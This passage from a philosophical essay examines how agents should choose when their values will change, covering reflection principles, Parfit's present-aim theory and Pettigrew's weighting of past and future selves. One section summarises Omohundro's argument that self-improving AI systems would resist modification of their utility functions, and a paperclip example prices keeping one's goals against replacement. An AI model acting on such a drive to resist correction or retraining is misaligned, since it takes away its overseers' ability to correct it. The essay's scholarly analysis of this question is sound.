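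A natural repair is to limit the principle to later credences that I know will be rational, and that I will reach from my present ones by a rational process. Pettigrew calls this the Weak Reflection Principle, and it no longer requires me to believe that I am in space.

On the objective-value view, Fernando expects to become less confident that charity is the better use of his money. Unrestricted reflection implies that he should already be less confident, and so should decline the pension scheme. Pettigrew finds it more natural to regard the coming shift as irrational, in which case Fernando can ignore it and sign. But nothing in the example shows that the older Fernando reasons badly. If he will have learned something about what parents owe their children, the younger Fernando should take that later opinion into account now. The two readings give opposite advice, and Fernando needs to know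 why his opinion will change to choose between them.

### Two reasonable rankings

The case of Fernando's partner, Franklin, is harder. His pension scheme lets him give a tenth of his pension to health charities, give it to education charities, or give nothing. He now prefers health to education and education to giving nothing. He has watched many relatives and acquaintances come to care more about education as they aged, and he knows that by the time he retires he will put it first. He thinks both rankings are reasonable, and that the change from one to the other will be too.

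The Weak Reflection Principle therefore applies to him and requires him to put education first already. Pettigrew thinks this can't be right. He compares Franklin to someone predicting a stock market crash from evidence that supports any credence between 0.44 and 0.47. This person starts at 0.45 and drifts up to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything. If both credences are reasonable responses to the evidence, foreseeing the drift is no reason to start at 0.46, because the later self, though rational, is no better informed.

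The example assumes that the same evidence can support more than one credence, which some philosophers deny. If they are right, at least one of Franklin's two rankings is mistaken, and he has to find out which.

Pettigrew explains the failure by splitting reflection into two claims. The first is that my present credence should be the average of the credences I would have if I learned what I will think later, which follows from the laws of probability alone. The second is that if I learn what I will think later, I should adopt that opinion now. The philosopher Ray Briggs has shown that this also follows if I am certain that I will change my credences only by updating on new evidence in the standard way, because learning my later opinion then amounts to learning the evidence behind it. But if I will change my mind for some other reason, my later opinion is just one more piece of evidence, and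 I have to decide how much weight to give it.

In a thought experiment by Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, ten people in a room share the same evidence about a series of hypotheses but have different methods of reasoning. For every hypothesis, nine of them reach the true conclusion and one reaches the opposite. Nobody can predict who will be wrong. Each person should therefore be 90% confident in a hypothesis that their own method supports.

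I ask one of the others at random. If she disagrees with me, we are equally likely to be the odd one out, so my confidence should drop to 50%. If she agrees, we must both be in the majority, and my confidence should rise to 100%, which is higher than hers was. I had an 80% chance of hearing agreement, and 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, so my original credence was the correctly weighted average of the two. But I don't simply adopt her opinion in either case. Pettigrew points out that the other nine people could equally be my own later selves.

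How far Franklin should move towards education therefore depends on why people's priorities change with age. Their later opinion is good evidence if experience teaches them something about what education does, but it may be no evidence if they only become absorbed in their grandchildren's schooling. Pettigrew's objectivist would have Franklin choose by his present credences once he has taken account of this.

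Franklin's later self would have no grounds for complaint, because both selves wanted to find out which cause was more valuable and the younger one used all the evidence he had. This defence works only if there is a fact about which cause is more valuable. If each ranking merely expresses what Franklin cares about at the time, then his younger self has overruled his older self, even if he knew what the older self would want, because he could know this without giving it any weight.

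Pettigrew rejects the objective-value view because it requires too many facts about value. Almost everyone agrees that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the theorem requires a single correct utility function, so there would also have to be a fact about whether a life in nature is better than a life among books, and by exactly how much. This is a strong objection to the view as a complete account of changing values, but the view can still apply to particular cases, since Nadia needed only to suspect that there was something about gardening to discover.

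### Reflection for desires

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, proposes a reflection principle for desires that doesn't depend on objective values. He calls it Desire Reflection. If Des(X) measures how desirable X is to a person, all things considered, then

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)).

Since the scale of desirability at each time is partly arbitrary, Arntzenius requires only that some permissible choice of scales makes the two sides equal. This doesn't help Fernando satisfy the principle, because changing a scale never reverses the order of two options, and he knows that his ranking will reverse.

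The principle allows foreseeable changes of taste, so someone who orders Friday's ice cream according to Friday's taste does not violate it. I may like bananas better than oranges today and know that I will like oranges better tomorrow. As Arntzenius explains in a note, I violate the principle only if I now want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning I will want an orange for that same lunch.

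For his own argument, Arntzenius needs only the weaker principle that learning new evidence should never by itself produce a violation. He supports it by imagining a friend who started with the same beliefs and utilities as you and has since learned more. The friend can't tell you what they learned but can advise you what to do, and you should surely take the advice. A later self who has only learned more is like this friend. But the argument relies on the friend sharing your utilities. Fernando's later self is more like a well-informed friend who wants something else, and being well informed doesn't make him a good judge of what Fernando should want.

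Schwarz derives a version of the principle from reflection for beliefs:

D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x.

Suppose you know that tomorrow you will learn something that rationally makes you desperate to go to Hamilton next weekend. You don't know what the news will be, but you can list every piece of news that would make the trip that desirable, and you are certain that you will learn one of them. By reflection for beliefs, you should be certain now that something on the list is true. If so, the trip is as desirable as it will seem tomorrow, so you should already want to go. This argument fails if a knock on the head will cause the desire, because you then can't infer that any such news exists.

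Schwarz denies that the averaging formula follows as well, and he offers a lottery as a counterexample. Mary can buy a ticket for $1 that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01% chance of winning. She buys one, and she is clearly right to. Later she forgets whether she bought a ticket and learns only whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope she didn't buy one, since gaining $1,000 is better than gaining $999, and losing nothing is better than losing $1. She can foresee this when she buys the ticket.

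If Mary is confident that she will buy the ticket, the average later desirability of not buying it is about $500, but its present desirability is only about ten cents. The average is wrong because it applies to not buying a 50% chance of winning that she gets only by buying.

In a later post, *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz distinguishes two meanings of preference. One concerns which news would be more welcome, and Mary's later hopes are preferences of this kind. The other concerns which choice is better. For this second kind, he still finds a reflection principle highly plausible: someone who would prefer A to B given every possible answer to a question should prefer A before hearing the answer. The lottery case doesn't undermine this principle, because if Mary learns that she won, she should conclude that she almost certainly won because she bought a ticket, and so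 has no reason to think buying it was a mistake.

A later preference can also be reasonable without being evidence of what the earlier self should choose. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a child now. She knows that she would love the child and be glad he existed, and that gladness would be reasonable. It still seems a bad reason to have a child at fourteen. If she waited, she could equally well predict that she would be glad she had waited, so the same reasoning would support both choices. Her gladness would come from her attachment to a particular child and would not show that having him at fourteen had been the better choice.

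### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The objective-value view also faces a technical objection, because it derives desires from beliefs about what is good. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 and again in 1996 that the simplest connection of this kind is impossible for a rational agent. His argument uses Bayesian decision theory, in which agents revise their credences on new evidence and maximise expected utility. As *Desire Beyond Belief* explains, that theory is compatible with the view that beliefs alone never require particular desires. Lewis's target was an additional thesis, which he called Desire-as-Belief:

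V(A) = P(Å).

Here Å is the proposition that A is good, and V(A) is the desirability of A on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is that a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as it believes that A is good.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) sets out the argument in its simplest form. Lewis assumed that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is, a condition called Invariance. If desirability equals credence in goodness both before and after the agent learns A, learning A can't change the agent's credence that A is good. A's truth and its goodness must therefore be probabilistically independent. But an agent that begins with this independence can lose it by learning something else.

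For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the town will build a new park and, independently, a 50% chance that a new park would be good. This gives four equally likely cases. A reliable friend then tells them that at least one of the two claims is true, which rules out the case in which both are false. A park would be good in two of the three remaining cases, so its desirability is now 2/3. The town builds the park in two of the three cases, but the park is good in only one of those. If the person now learns that the town will build it, their credence that it would be good falls to 1/2, so its desirability must fall too, which invariance rules out.

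*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* replies that Invariance is false in the version of decision theory that Lewis used, which Richard Jeffrey developed. Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome the news of something would be, and news of what one already knows isn't welcome or unwelcome. Jeffrey gives such news a desirability of zero, so that for any proposition B,

P(B) × V(B) + P(not-B) × V(not-B) = 0.

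If there is a 50% chance that the town will build the park, the news that it will might have a desirability of 10, and the news that it won't, −10. If the chance rises to 90%, these become 2 and −18. The park is still 20 units better than no park, but the good news is less of a surprise. As the chance approaches 100%, the desirability of the good news approaches zero. Learning that something is true therefore usually changes its desirability, which contradicts a premise of Lewis's argument.

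The reply doesn't rescue Desire-as-Belief itself. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects, on other grounds, every version with only two levels of goodness. It defends the view that a rational agent's desires match its expectation of how good things are, where goodness comes in many degrees. This view is consistent with Bayesian theory as long as the content of claims about value is not fixed.

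Pettigrew's formula also works with degrees of value. It avoids Lewis's argument in a further way, by using the agent's credences on the supposition that the agent takes the option in question. In the example, the person's credence that the park is good, supposing that the town builds it, is 1/2 at the start. It stays at 1/2 after the friend's report and after the person learns that the town will build the park. A desire that matched this credence would not have to change at either step.

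## Choosing by present values alone

Effie and Franklin could treat their later opinions as evidence about what is worth wanting. Suppose Fernando can't, because he expects to lose interest in charity without learning anything. One answer is that he should choose by the values he has today. On this view, an agent's utility function at the time of choice alone determines what the agent should choose. What a later self will want matters, like any other fact, only as far as the present function gives it weight.

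Parfit (1984) calls this the present-aim theory in *Reasons and Persons* and describes three versions. On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires they have when they act. It counts only desires for things wanted for their own sake, and gives stronger desires more weight. The deliberative version uses the desires the person would have at that time if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. The critical version, which Parfit accepts, adds that some desires are irrational and that others may be rationally required. His example of irrationality is a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday.

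The word "present" refers to when a person has a desire, not to what the desire is about. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end for good in a minute. If he presses a button, the agony will stop at once but return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about their present state of mind would press it. The present-aim theory doesn't recommend pressing it to anyone who now cares about the next fifty years, as nearly everyone does. Fernando can therefore choose by his present values and still save for his old age.

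### The paperclip argument

The best argument for the view starts from what a utility function is about. In a reply to *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, a machine that values only paperclips learns that someone will soon give it a utility function without paperclips in it. The machine wants paperclips, not "the satisfaction of my utility function, whatever that is". If it wanted only that satisfaction, the goal would refer only to itself and be empty. Its later function is therefore not part of how it ranks its options, and it would have no reason to serve that function even if it could predict it perfectly.

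Fernando is in the same position. He wants the charities to have the money, which is different from wanting his wishes fulfilled. If a friend tells him to choose by the average of his present and later utility functions, he will ask why he should, and only an answer that appeals to something he already cares about can move him. Another commenter makes the same point by denying that there is any "universal magic register of things that 'count'".

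The argument shows that later values can't move an agent who has no present concern for them, but it doesn't quite rule out that they give the agent a reason. Parfit leaves open whether we have a reason to help someone in need even if we don't care about them, and his critical version is compatible with our having one. If we do, Fernando might also have a reason, independent of his present desires, to consider his later self.

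### What follows for trades

Whether the view favors the 50-for-1 trade depends on what kind of desire the agent now has for the daily benefit. Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want this only if I will still feel like swimming then. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and coming to hope strongly that she succeeds in her ambitions, although he knows he will soon stop thinking about her.

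If the daily benefit is like the swim, today's function gives no value to payments that arrive after the desire has gone. The agent should then discount by qⁿ, and at a 5% daily chance of change it should refuse the trade. If the benefit is like the stranger's success, every payment counts in full and the agent should accept. Fernando's wish to help charities is unconditional, so he should sign.

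An agent can use the same reasoning to decide how much to give up to prevent a change. Suppose the machine will make 1,000 paperclips if its function stays the same and 100 if someone replaces it. It should give up as many as 900 paperclips to keep its function, and it should agree to the replacement if someone offers it more than 900. Neither figure depends on how the bargain scores under the later function.

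If the machine can't prevent the change, anything it leaves unspent is wasted by its present standards. When it knows the date, it should invest its money until shortly beforehand and then spend it all on paperclips. When it doesn't know the date, it has to compare the return on its money with the risk of waiting. Suppose it has £100, earns 5% a year, and faces a 3% chance each year that its function changes. Waiting a year gives it an expected 0.97 × £105 = £101.85 for paperclips, so it should wait. If the chance is 6%, the figure is £98.70 and it should spend now. The break-even chance is just under 4.8%. (This assumes that the price of paperclips stays the same.)

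The forum reply lists other precautions. The machine could build more paperclip makers to carry on after it stops, or make a deal with its later self. For people, the writer suggests writing down what you want and why, reading it every day, and converting others to your cause. The writer also warns that these measures serve your present values to the detriment of your future ones. Threatening yourself with a penalty may even make you hate the task and change your mind sooner.

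Most people have less reason than the machine to spend everything before a change, because they already want their later selves to be comfortable. But, as in the knives example, they have to weigh that wish against their other present values.

### Why an agent might protect its utility function

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) uses similar reasoning to argue that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

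An agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. Changing those goals is itself an action, and it affects everything the agent does afterwards. An agent that pursues new goals will usually do less for the old ones, so its current goals usually give it a reason to avoid the change. In an example from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), an arsonist persuades an agent that loves books to adopt the goal of burning them, and the agent then works against everything it used to want. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a robot that values only chess would resist even a change that made it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

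This reasoning assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Omohundro defends this assumption by arguing that others could exploit an agent that didn't. The reasoning also assumes that the agent can predict what a changed version of itself would do, and that its goals concern the world outside it. If the robot's goal is instead to raise the number in its internal record of games won, it can raise the number directly without playing.

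The conclusion fails if the present utility function is indifferent to the effects of the change. A chess robot that will be scrapped by noon has no reason to resist a change that takes effect at one o'clock. The conclusion also fails if the agent values the change itself. Omohundro imagines an agent whose utility is how long its stored utility function equals zero. The agent does best by rewriting that function, though he doubts that anyone would want to build such an agent. A utility function might also take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use.

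Another exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, arises when others can see what the agent values. Suppose the robot has the resources for 100 games of chess and a thief can steal enough for 40. After a theft, the robot could still play 60 games, but punishing the thief would reduce that to 50. A robot that values only chess won't punish the thief, and a thief who knows this will steal. If the robot visibly rewrites its utility function to value revenge, the thief stays away and the robot plays all 100 games. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends the point to bargaining, promises and blackmail, and notes that the function must be at least partly observable.

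Weak agents may also sell their values. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its goals than be destroyed. In all these exceptions to the claim that agents protect their values, the agent gives up all or part of its function because its present function favours doing so. The exceptions are therefore consistent with the view that agents should choose by their present values.

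### Broccoli and burning books

Choosing by present values alone can look foolish when only a taste will change. Pettigrew once told his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to: "Then I would end up eating it and I hate it!" The joke depends on plainly bad reasoning, since if he will like broccoli later, he has no reason to dread eating it then.

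But he is mistaken about what he values now. Like someone ordering ice cream for Friday, he wants to enjoy his food, so his present values already favour learning to like broccoli, if only because he would have more pleasant meals to choose from.

The book lover could say something similar: "Why would I want to enjoy burning books? I would end up burning them." Nobody would laugh at this, because she cares about the books as well as her own enjoyment, and burning destroys them whether or not she enjoys it. To apply the present-aim theory, a person has to ask whether they value a thing itself or only the pleasure it gives them. People can easily get this wrong, particularly when a strong dislike makes the thing itself seem bad.

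### Nagel on reasons and time

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a deeper objection in *The Possibility of Altruism*. He argued that if I will have a reason to do something later, I already have a reason to prepare for it. Nadia will have a reason to garden when she is fifty, so on this argument she has a reason at thirty to join the waiting list, even if she doesn't yet care about her later self. If Nagel is right, the paperclip argument describes what agents want but leaves out some of their reasons.

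Parfit replies that the argument, if it works, proves more than a prudent person wants. Nagel also held that reasons are impersonal, so that a reason for one person to relieve a pain is a reason for everyone. Someone who accepts both claims must care about strangers as well as about their own later years. Many defenders of prudence think I may favour myself over other people but not the present over other times. Parfit finds this position unstable, because an agent deciding what to do asks "What should I do now?", and "now" picks out a time just as "I" picks out a person. So if a reason can apply to only one person, it can also apply to that person at only one time. Parfit notes that by 1984 Nagel himself had come to believe that reasons can be relative.

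The analogy between people and times does not settle the matter. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, argues that defenders of prudence need no special argument for treating the two differently. Parfit himself thinks, without giving an argument, that pain matters to what we should do in a way that the smell of eucalyptus may not. Adams concludes that the dispute ultimately depends on intuition.

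The two sides disagree less when a person's ideals change. Nagel imagines a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel allows that the young man may give these later values no weight if he is convinced they are worthless. His reasons would still be timeless, because he would regard his present values as valid for the future too. Parfit replies that the best the young man can do is act on the values he now believes to be valid, which is what the present-aim theory recommends. Nobody can sincerely say "This is true, but I don't believe it", although anyone can say "This is true, but I may stop believing it". Fernando can likewise think that his present view of charity is right while accepting that he may stop believing it.

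If the young man thinks of both sets of values as mere preferences, however, Nagel's principle requires him to keep a respectable middle age possible. Parfit tests this principle with a past desire of his own. From the age of seven until he was twenty-four, he most wanted to be a poet, whether or not the desire lasted. He has since lost the desire, though he thinks no less of poetry. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, he still has a strong reason to write poems, which most people would find hard to believe. But if a desire can stop giving us reasons once it is over, we need to explain why a desire that hasn't begun should already give us reasons as strong as a present one does.

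One good reply is that Nadia will be there at fifty to enjoy her garden, whereas writing poems now can't please the boy who wanted to write them. But this reply relies on her future enjoyment rather than her future desire, and the critical version can already take enjoyment into account. Parfit says it could require everyone to care equally about all parts of their life, provided it doesn't require this to be their strongest concern. Fernando would then have to give some weight to his comfort in retirement but could still sign the pension form. *Parfit's P* points out that Parfit rejects some forms of the critical version but leaves several possible. How far the present-aim theory differs from ordinary prudence depends on which of these is right.

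### Wanting to want something else

An agent that always chooses by its present values may keep them forever, even if they are narrow. Pettigrew calls this danger parochialism. In his example, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does. He feels sure his preferences will become more like hers if he spends more time with her.

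A supporter of the present-aim theory can tell Giang to see more of Gail, because his wish to be like her is one of his present values. That wish is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to a general rule of this kind, which Pettigrew calls the Utility of Utility Solution. In one version, a person averages the utility functions they might have, weighting each by how much they would like to have it.

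Suppose Giang's present utility function assigns 2 to an evening with Gail and 8 to an evening of serious reading, while the function he would like to have assigns them 9 and 5. We have to assume that both functions use the same scale. If he gives his present function a weight of 1/4 and the other a weight of 3/4, the evening with Gail scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.25 and the reading scores 5.75. He should see Gail, although his present function alone strongly favours reading.

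The rule gives no clear answer if second-order preferences change too. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers to remain childless and is content with that preference, but who would prefer parenthood after becoming a parent and be equally content with that. To choose between these second-order preferences, the person could consult their third-order preferences, but those may change as well. Pettigrew can imagine wishing that he valued Handel above *The X Factor* while hating himself for the snobbery of that wish, but he finds anything beyond this third level far-fetched. So the person must either keep appealing to higher levels without end or run out of preferences to consult.

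The present-aim theory avoids the regress because it uses only the preferences, at every level, that the person has when choosing. It implies that the person in Pettigrew's example should stay childless. But it also implies that someone whose present preferences all support one another has no reason to change them for their own sake, however narrow they are. Having approved of earlier changes doesn't provide a reason either. The forum poster once wanted to be a neurosurgeon, at another time valued nothing at all, and now disapproves of most of what they did under their old values. But they are judging by their new values, which would favour the change whether or not it was an improvement.

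Giang's case is also complicated, because his present preferences conflict. Pettigrew compares him to someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C. This person has to give up one opinion, but consistency alone doesn't determine which. Similarly, Giang could learn to enjoy frivolity or stop admiring Gail. Parfit says the critical version might give no weight to desires that a person wishes they didn't have, which would favour Gail, but Pettigrew sees no principled reason for the higher-level preference to take priority.

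The philosopher Sarah Moss raised a different objection to Pettigrew. She suggested that a person's present utilities already include how much weight they want to give their later values, so there is no problem left to solve. Pettigrew agrees that this would be correct if a utility function only summarized a person's preferences between options. But then someone who ignores their later values and someone who weighs them equally with their present ones would both already be following the rule "choose by your present function", so the rule would give neither of them any guidance.

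Like Strohmaier and Messerli, who treat preferences as mental states, Pettigrew thinks that utilities describe something real in a person's mind. He therefore distinguishes what someone values at a particular time, which he calls local values, from the values they should use to make decisions. At thirty, Nadia's boredom with gardening is a local value. She should join the waiting list if a unit of her later utility counts for more than 0.2 of a present unit. Under the present-aim theory, her present self sets that weight, but if she hasn't yet decided how much she cares about herself at fifty, she can't use the theory to choose between 0.1 and 0.3.

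## Weighing the values of earlier and later selves

Nadia could count her later self's values in their own right, rather than letting her present self decide how much weight they get. The simplest way is to judge each part of a life by the values the person holds at the time.

### Scoring each moment by its own values

To apply this rule, we divide a life into moments, score each moment by how well it satisfies the preferences held at that moment, and add up the scores. We did this with days in the second sum for the 50-for-1 trade. Pettigrew calls the rule admirably democratic, since each self judges only the time it lives through. The rule also gives the right answers about Friday's ice cream and Erik's theme park.

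The rule goes wrong with Chinara, who has been planning a novel for years. While she writes it, she will very much want to have finished a novel, but she will put no value on writing or on half a book. Other writers have told her that the wish disappears once the book is done, so by the time she has what she wanted, she will no longer care about it. The rule therefore gives the project a score of zero, and even the smallest drawback makes it a mistake. Pettigrew thinks Chinara could rationally write the book, because every day she would be working towards what she then values most. People also work for things they know they won't live to see.

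We can fix the rule by having each self score the whole life, not just its own moment. Suppose that for two years Chinara assigns a utility of 10 to a life in which she finishes the novel, and afterwards assigns it 0. Those two years now count in the novel's favour, even though she stops wanting the book before she has it. Pettigrew does not object to this version, which is a special case of his own proposal.

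The original rule's second fault is that, like the forum writer's reasoning about Civil War books, it recommends acquiring whatever values the world will satisfy, even if that means giving up a cause. Pettigrew doubts that a person who would make every such change really values anything.

### Averaging the selves' utilities

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has two job offers. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. As a conservation officer, she would mostly follow protocols written by committees, with some room for her own judgement. As a police officer, she would have very little room for it, which she would find frustrating given her present values. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity much more, and the work will then suit her.

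Suppose, using invented figures, that conservation work is worth 6 to Aneri both now and later, because that job won't change her values. Police work is worth 3 by her present values and 7 by the values it would give her. By her present values, conservation comes out ahead, 6 to 3. Once she has settled into either job, police work comes out ahead on moment-by-moment scoring, 7 to 6.

Pettigrew thinks that both comparisons matter. He treats Aneri as a group made up of her past, present and possible future selves, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. His Aggregate Utility Solution gives the group a utility for each course her life might take:

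U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s).

Here s is a course of life, Uᵢ is the utility function she has at time i in that life, and the weights αᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1. The value of an option a is then the usual expected utility,

V(a) = Σ P(s, supposing a) × U(s).

Pettigrew uses the present self's probabilities because, as in Franklin's case, a later self can't complain about them if they rest on the best available evidence. But he averages the selves' utilities, because they don't all want the same outcomes.

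Let w be the weight on Aneri's later self. Conservation scores 6 whatever w is. Police work scores 3(1 − w) + 7w = 3 + 4w, which is more than 6 only if w is more than 3/4. Pettigrew's own figures are 5 for conservation and, for police work, 3 for the earlier self and 10 for the later self. With those figures, she should join the police if her later self gets more than 2/7 of the weight. Aneri therefore has to know how much she would come to like the job, not just that she would like it.

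Each self's values count only towards lives in which that self exists. In Pettigrew's figures, the police officer Aneri might become would give conservation work a utility of 1, but Pettigrew leaves this number out of the sum because that self won't exist if she chooses conservation. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, applies the same restriction to someone deciding whether to adopt a child. Among the person's possible future selves, only those who would exist if the person adopted count in valuing adoption.

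### Why utilities, and why an average

One could combine the selves' rankings of the options and ignore their utilities. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet three conditions at once. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. No single individual's ranking may always determine the group's. And the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the individuals rank those two.

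Pettigrew would give up the last condition, but his more basic objection is that rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers something. Suppose a person's three selves give option A utilities of 10, 4 and 7, and option B utilities of 1, 5 and 3. Another person's selves give A 5, 1 and 6, and B 4, 10 and 4. In both people, the first and third selves prefer A and the second prefers B, so any method based on rankings must treat the two people alike. But averaging the utilities favors A for the first person, by 7 to 3, and B for the second, by 6 to 4.

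Averaging the selves' expected utilities has a different fault, because selves can agree for opposite reasons. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura assigns the biography a utility of 3 and the drama −5, and Noni does the reverse. Each is 75% confident that it is the film they would like, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, against 0 from staying at home. Yet whichever film it is, one will gain 3 and the other will lose 5, an average of −1. Pettigrew concludes that a group should combine its members' beliefs and utilities rather than the verdicts based on them.

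This has an awkward consequence, which he credits to Matthias Hild. Maura and Noni should go if they describe the outcome simply as "seeing *Washington*", since both give that 1, but they should stay at home if they distinguish the two films. Pettigrew shows that the same thing can happen to one person deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. In a version with one later date, the prospective parent thinks there is a 50% chance that Sophie will be an introvert. He now values being her parent at 2 either way, and not adopting at 1. In five years he will be either 75% confident that she is an introvert or 75% confident that she is not, and will value being the parent of the type he expects at 6 and of the other type at −10. His later expected utility for adopting is therefore 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2. Both selves give the outcome 2 if it is described simply as "adopting Sophie", so he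 should adopt.

Suppose we distinguish the two types of child, and his later opinion will be right only half the time. The later self's average falls to 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2. With equal weights, adopting scores 0, and he should not adopt. But if his later opinion will be right 75% of the time, as its confidence implies, the average is 2 under either description and the conflict disappears. Pettigrew's full example also involves overconfidence. Pettigrew says that the person's credences satisfy the reflection principle, but the probabilities he gives include a one-in-three chance that the later self is certain of Sophie's type and wrong. So the example is a problem for someone who expects to become overconfident. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in so much detail that adding more would not change any self's utilities.

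He defends weighted averages over other ways of combining utilities with a dominance argument based on what he calls the Principle of Minimal Mutilation, that the group's utilities should stay close to those of its members. Suppose one self gives options A, B and C utilities of 6, 2 and 4.5, another gives them 2, 6 and 4.5, and the proposed group utilities are 5, 5 and 4.5. If we measure distance by adding up the squared differences, this proposal is 1 + 9 = 10 from each self. The plain average, 4, 4 and 4.5, is only 4 + 4 = 8 from each, so neither self has a reason to prefer the proposal. Under the proposal, A and B are tied for best, while under the average C is best.

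More generally, if a group's utilities are not a weighted average of its members' utilities, some weighted average is closer to every member's utilities. The argument depends on measuring distance by squared differences, and a different measure might support a different method. It also doesn't determine which weights to use. Giving the present self all the weight still produces a weighted average, so the present-aim theory meets the requirement, as do Pettigrew's more even-handed proposals.

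### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

Aneri can average her 3 and her 7 only if they are on the same scale. If we halve her later utility function, police work is worth 3.5 to her later self, and its weighted average is below 6 whatever the weights. If we double it, police work is worth 14 to her later self, and she should join the police if that self gets more than 3/11 of the weight.

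We can measure the strength of a single self's preferences by the risks the person would take. The economist John Harsanyi gives the example of someone who risked his life escaping from a despotic government so that he could go to university, which is good evidence that he valued education very highly. To put numbers on such preferences, we give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the person is indifferent between some other outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 0.7. But the choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so we can't use this method alone to compare one self's scale with another's.

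We could declare that every self's worst outcome is equally bad for it and every self's best outcome equally good. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible things. Suppose a lemon ice cream is halfway between the worst and best outcomes he has thought of, so its utility is 0.5. He then imagines something so bad that the distance from worst to best doubles. The ice cream is now three quarters of the way from worst to best, so its utility rises to 0.75, although he likes it no more than before. A later self with a darker imagination would gain influence over Aneri's choice in the same way.

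Harsanyi's own solution was to have one person imagine being each of the others. Aneri would compare being her present self in the conservation job with being her later self in the police. This requires her to imagine police work as someone whose values she doesn't yet share would experience it, and the philosopher L. A. Paul denies that people can do this before certain life-changing experiences.

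The philosopher Jacob Ross faced a similar problem in comparing moral theories, and suggested finding two outcomes on which all the theories agree. For Aneri, these might be a month of toothache, which we set at 0, and a month's holiday, which we set at 1. Suppose she would now give up the holiday for a chance of a police career, with toothache otherwise, only if that chance were at least one in three. Police work is then worth 3 to her. If her later self would accept a chance as low as one in seven, police work is worth 7 to that self. This comparison works only if toothache and holidays will matter exactly as much to her later as they do now, which we can't test by offering her gambles.

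Pettigrew concludes that none of the standard proposals works for selves, but that a closely related one does. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) describes Pettigrew's view as requiring the present self to judge how far its utility for something differs from another self's. She objects that this asks too much of real people, especially when the other self is in the distant past or future.

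Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, is less worried, pointing out that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Some comparisons don't need a common scale. If Aneri would like her life in one job and dislike it in the other, her later selves' attitudes favour the first job whatever units we use. But if she would like both lives, as she does on the figures above, the comparison does need a common scale.

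### How much each self counts

In a blog post about his book, Pettigrew argues that the present self must give some weight to future selves, because its decisions affect them, and to past selves who made sacrifices it now benefits from. It may be allowed to favour itself a little. He does not give a formula for the weights, and he accepts that this leaves a lot of freedom.

Blandine has given up music for physics. On the day a university offers her a place, friends invite her to join a new band, and she has to decide how much her past preferences should count. Suppose her past selves rate a life in the band 9 and a life in physics 3, while her present and future selves rate them 2 and 7. She should join the band only if her past selves get more than 5/11 of the weight, or about 45%. She may owe something to the girl who practised every evening, but that is a lot of weight to give her past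 selves.

Philosophers disagree about whether people owe their past selves anything. Viganò reports that in an earlier paper Bykvist counted a past preference only if the present self still shares it, which gives Blandine's musical past no weight. Dorsey argued in 2021 that finishing a project benefits the past self who cared about it. On his view, prudence can require people to complete projects they have lost interest in, if the benefit to their other selves outweighs the harm to the present one. Viganò thinks this risks alienating people from their own lives. Pettigrew's appeal to gratitude is more moderate, because it gives a past self a claim only if that self gave something up.

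For future selves, he draws on Parfit, who argued that a person may care less about a later self the more weakly the two are connected by memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. Giving less weight to weakly connected selves partly addresses the worry about acquiring whatever values the world will satisfy. If a change severs most of these connections, the later self gets little weight, so its satisfaction can't easily justify the change.

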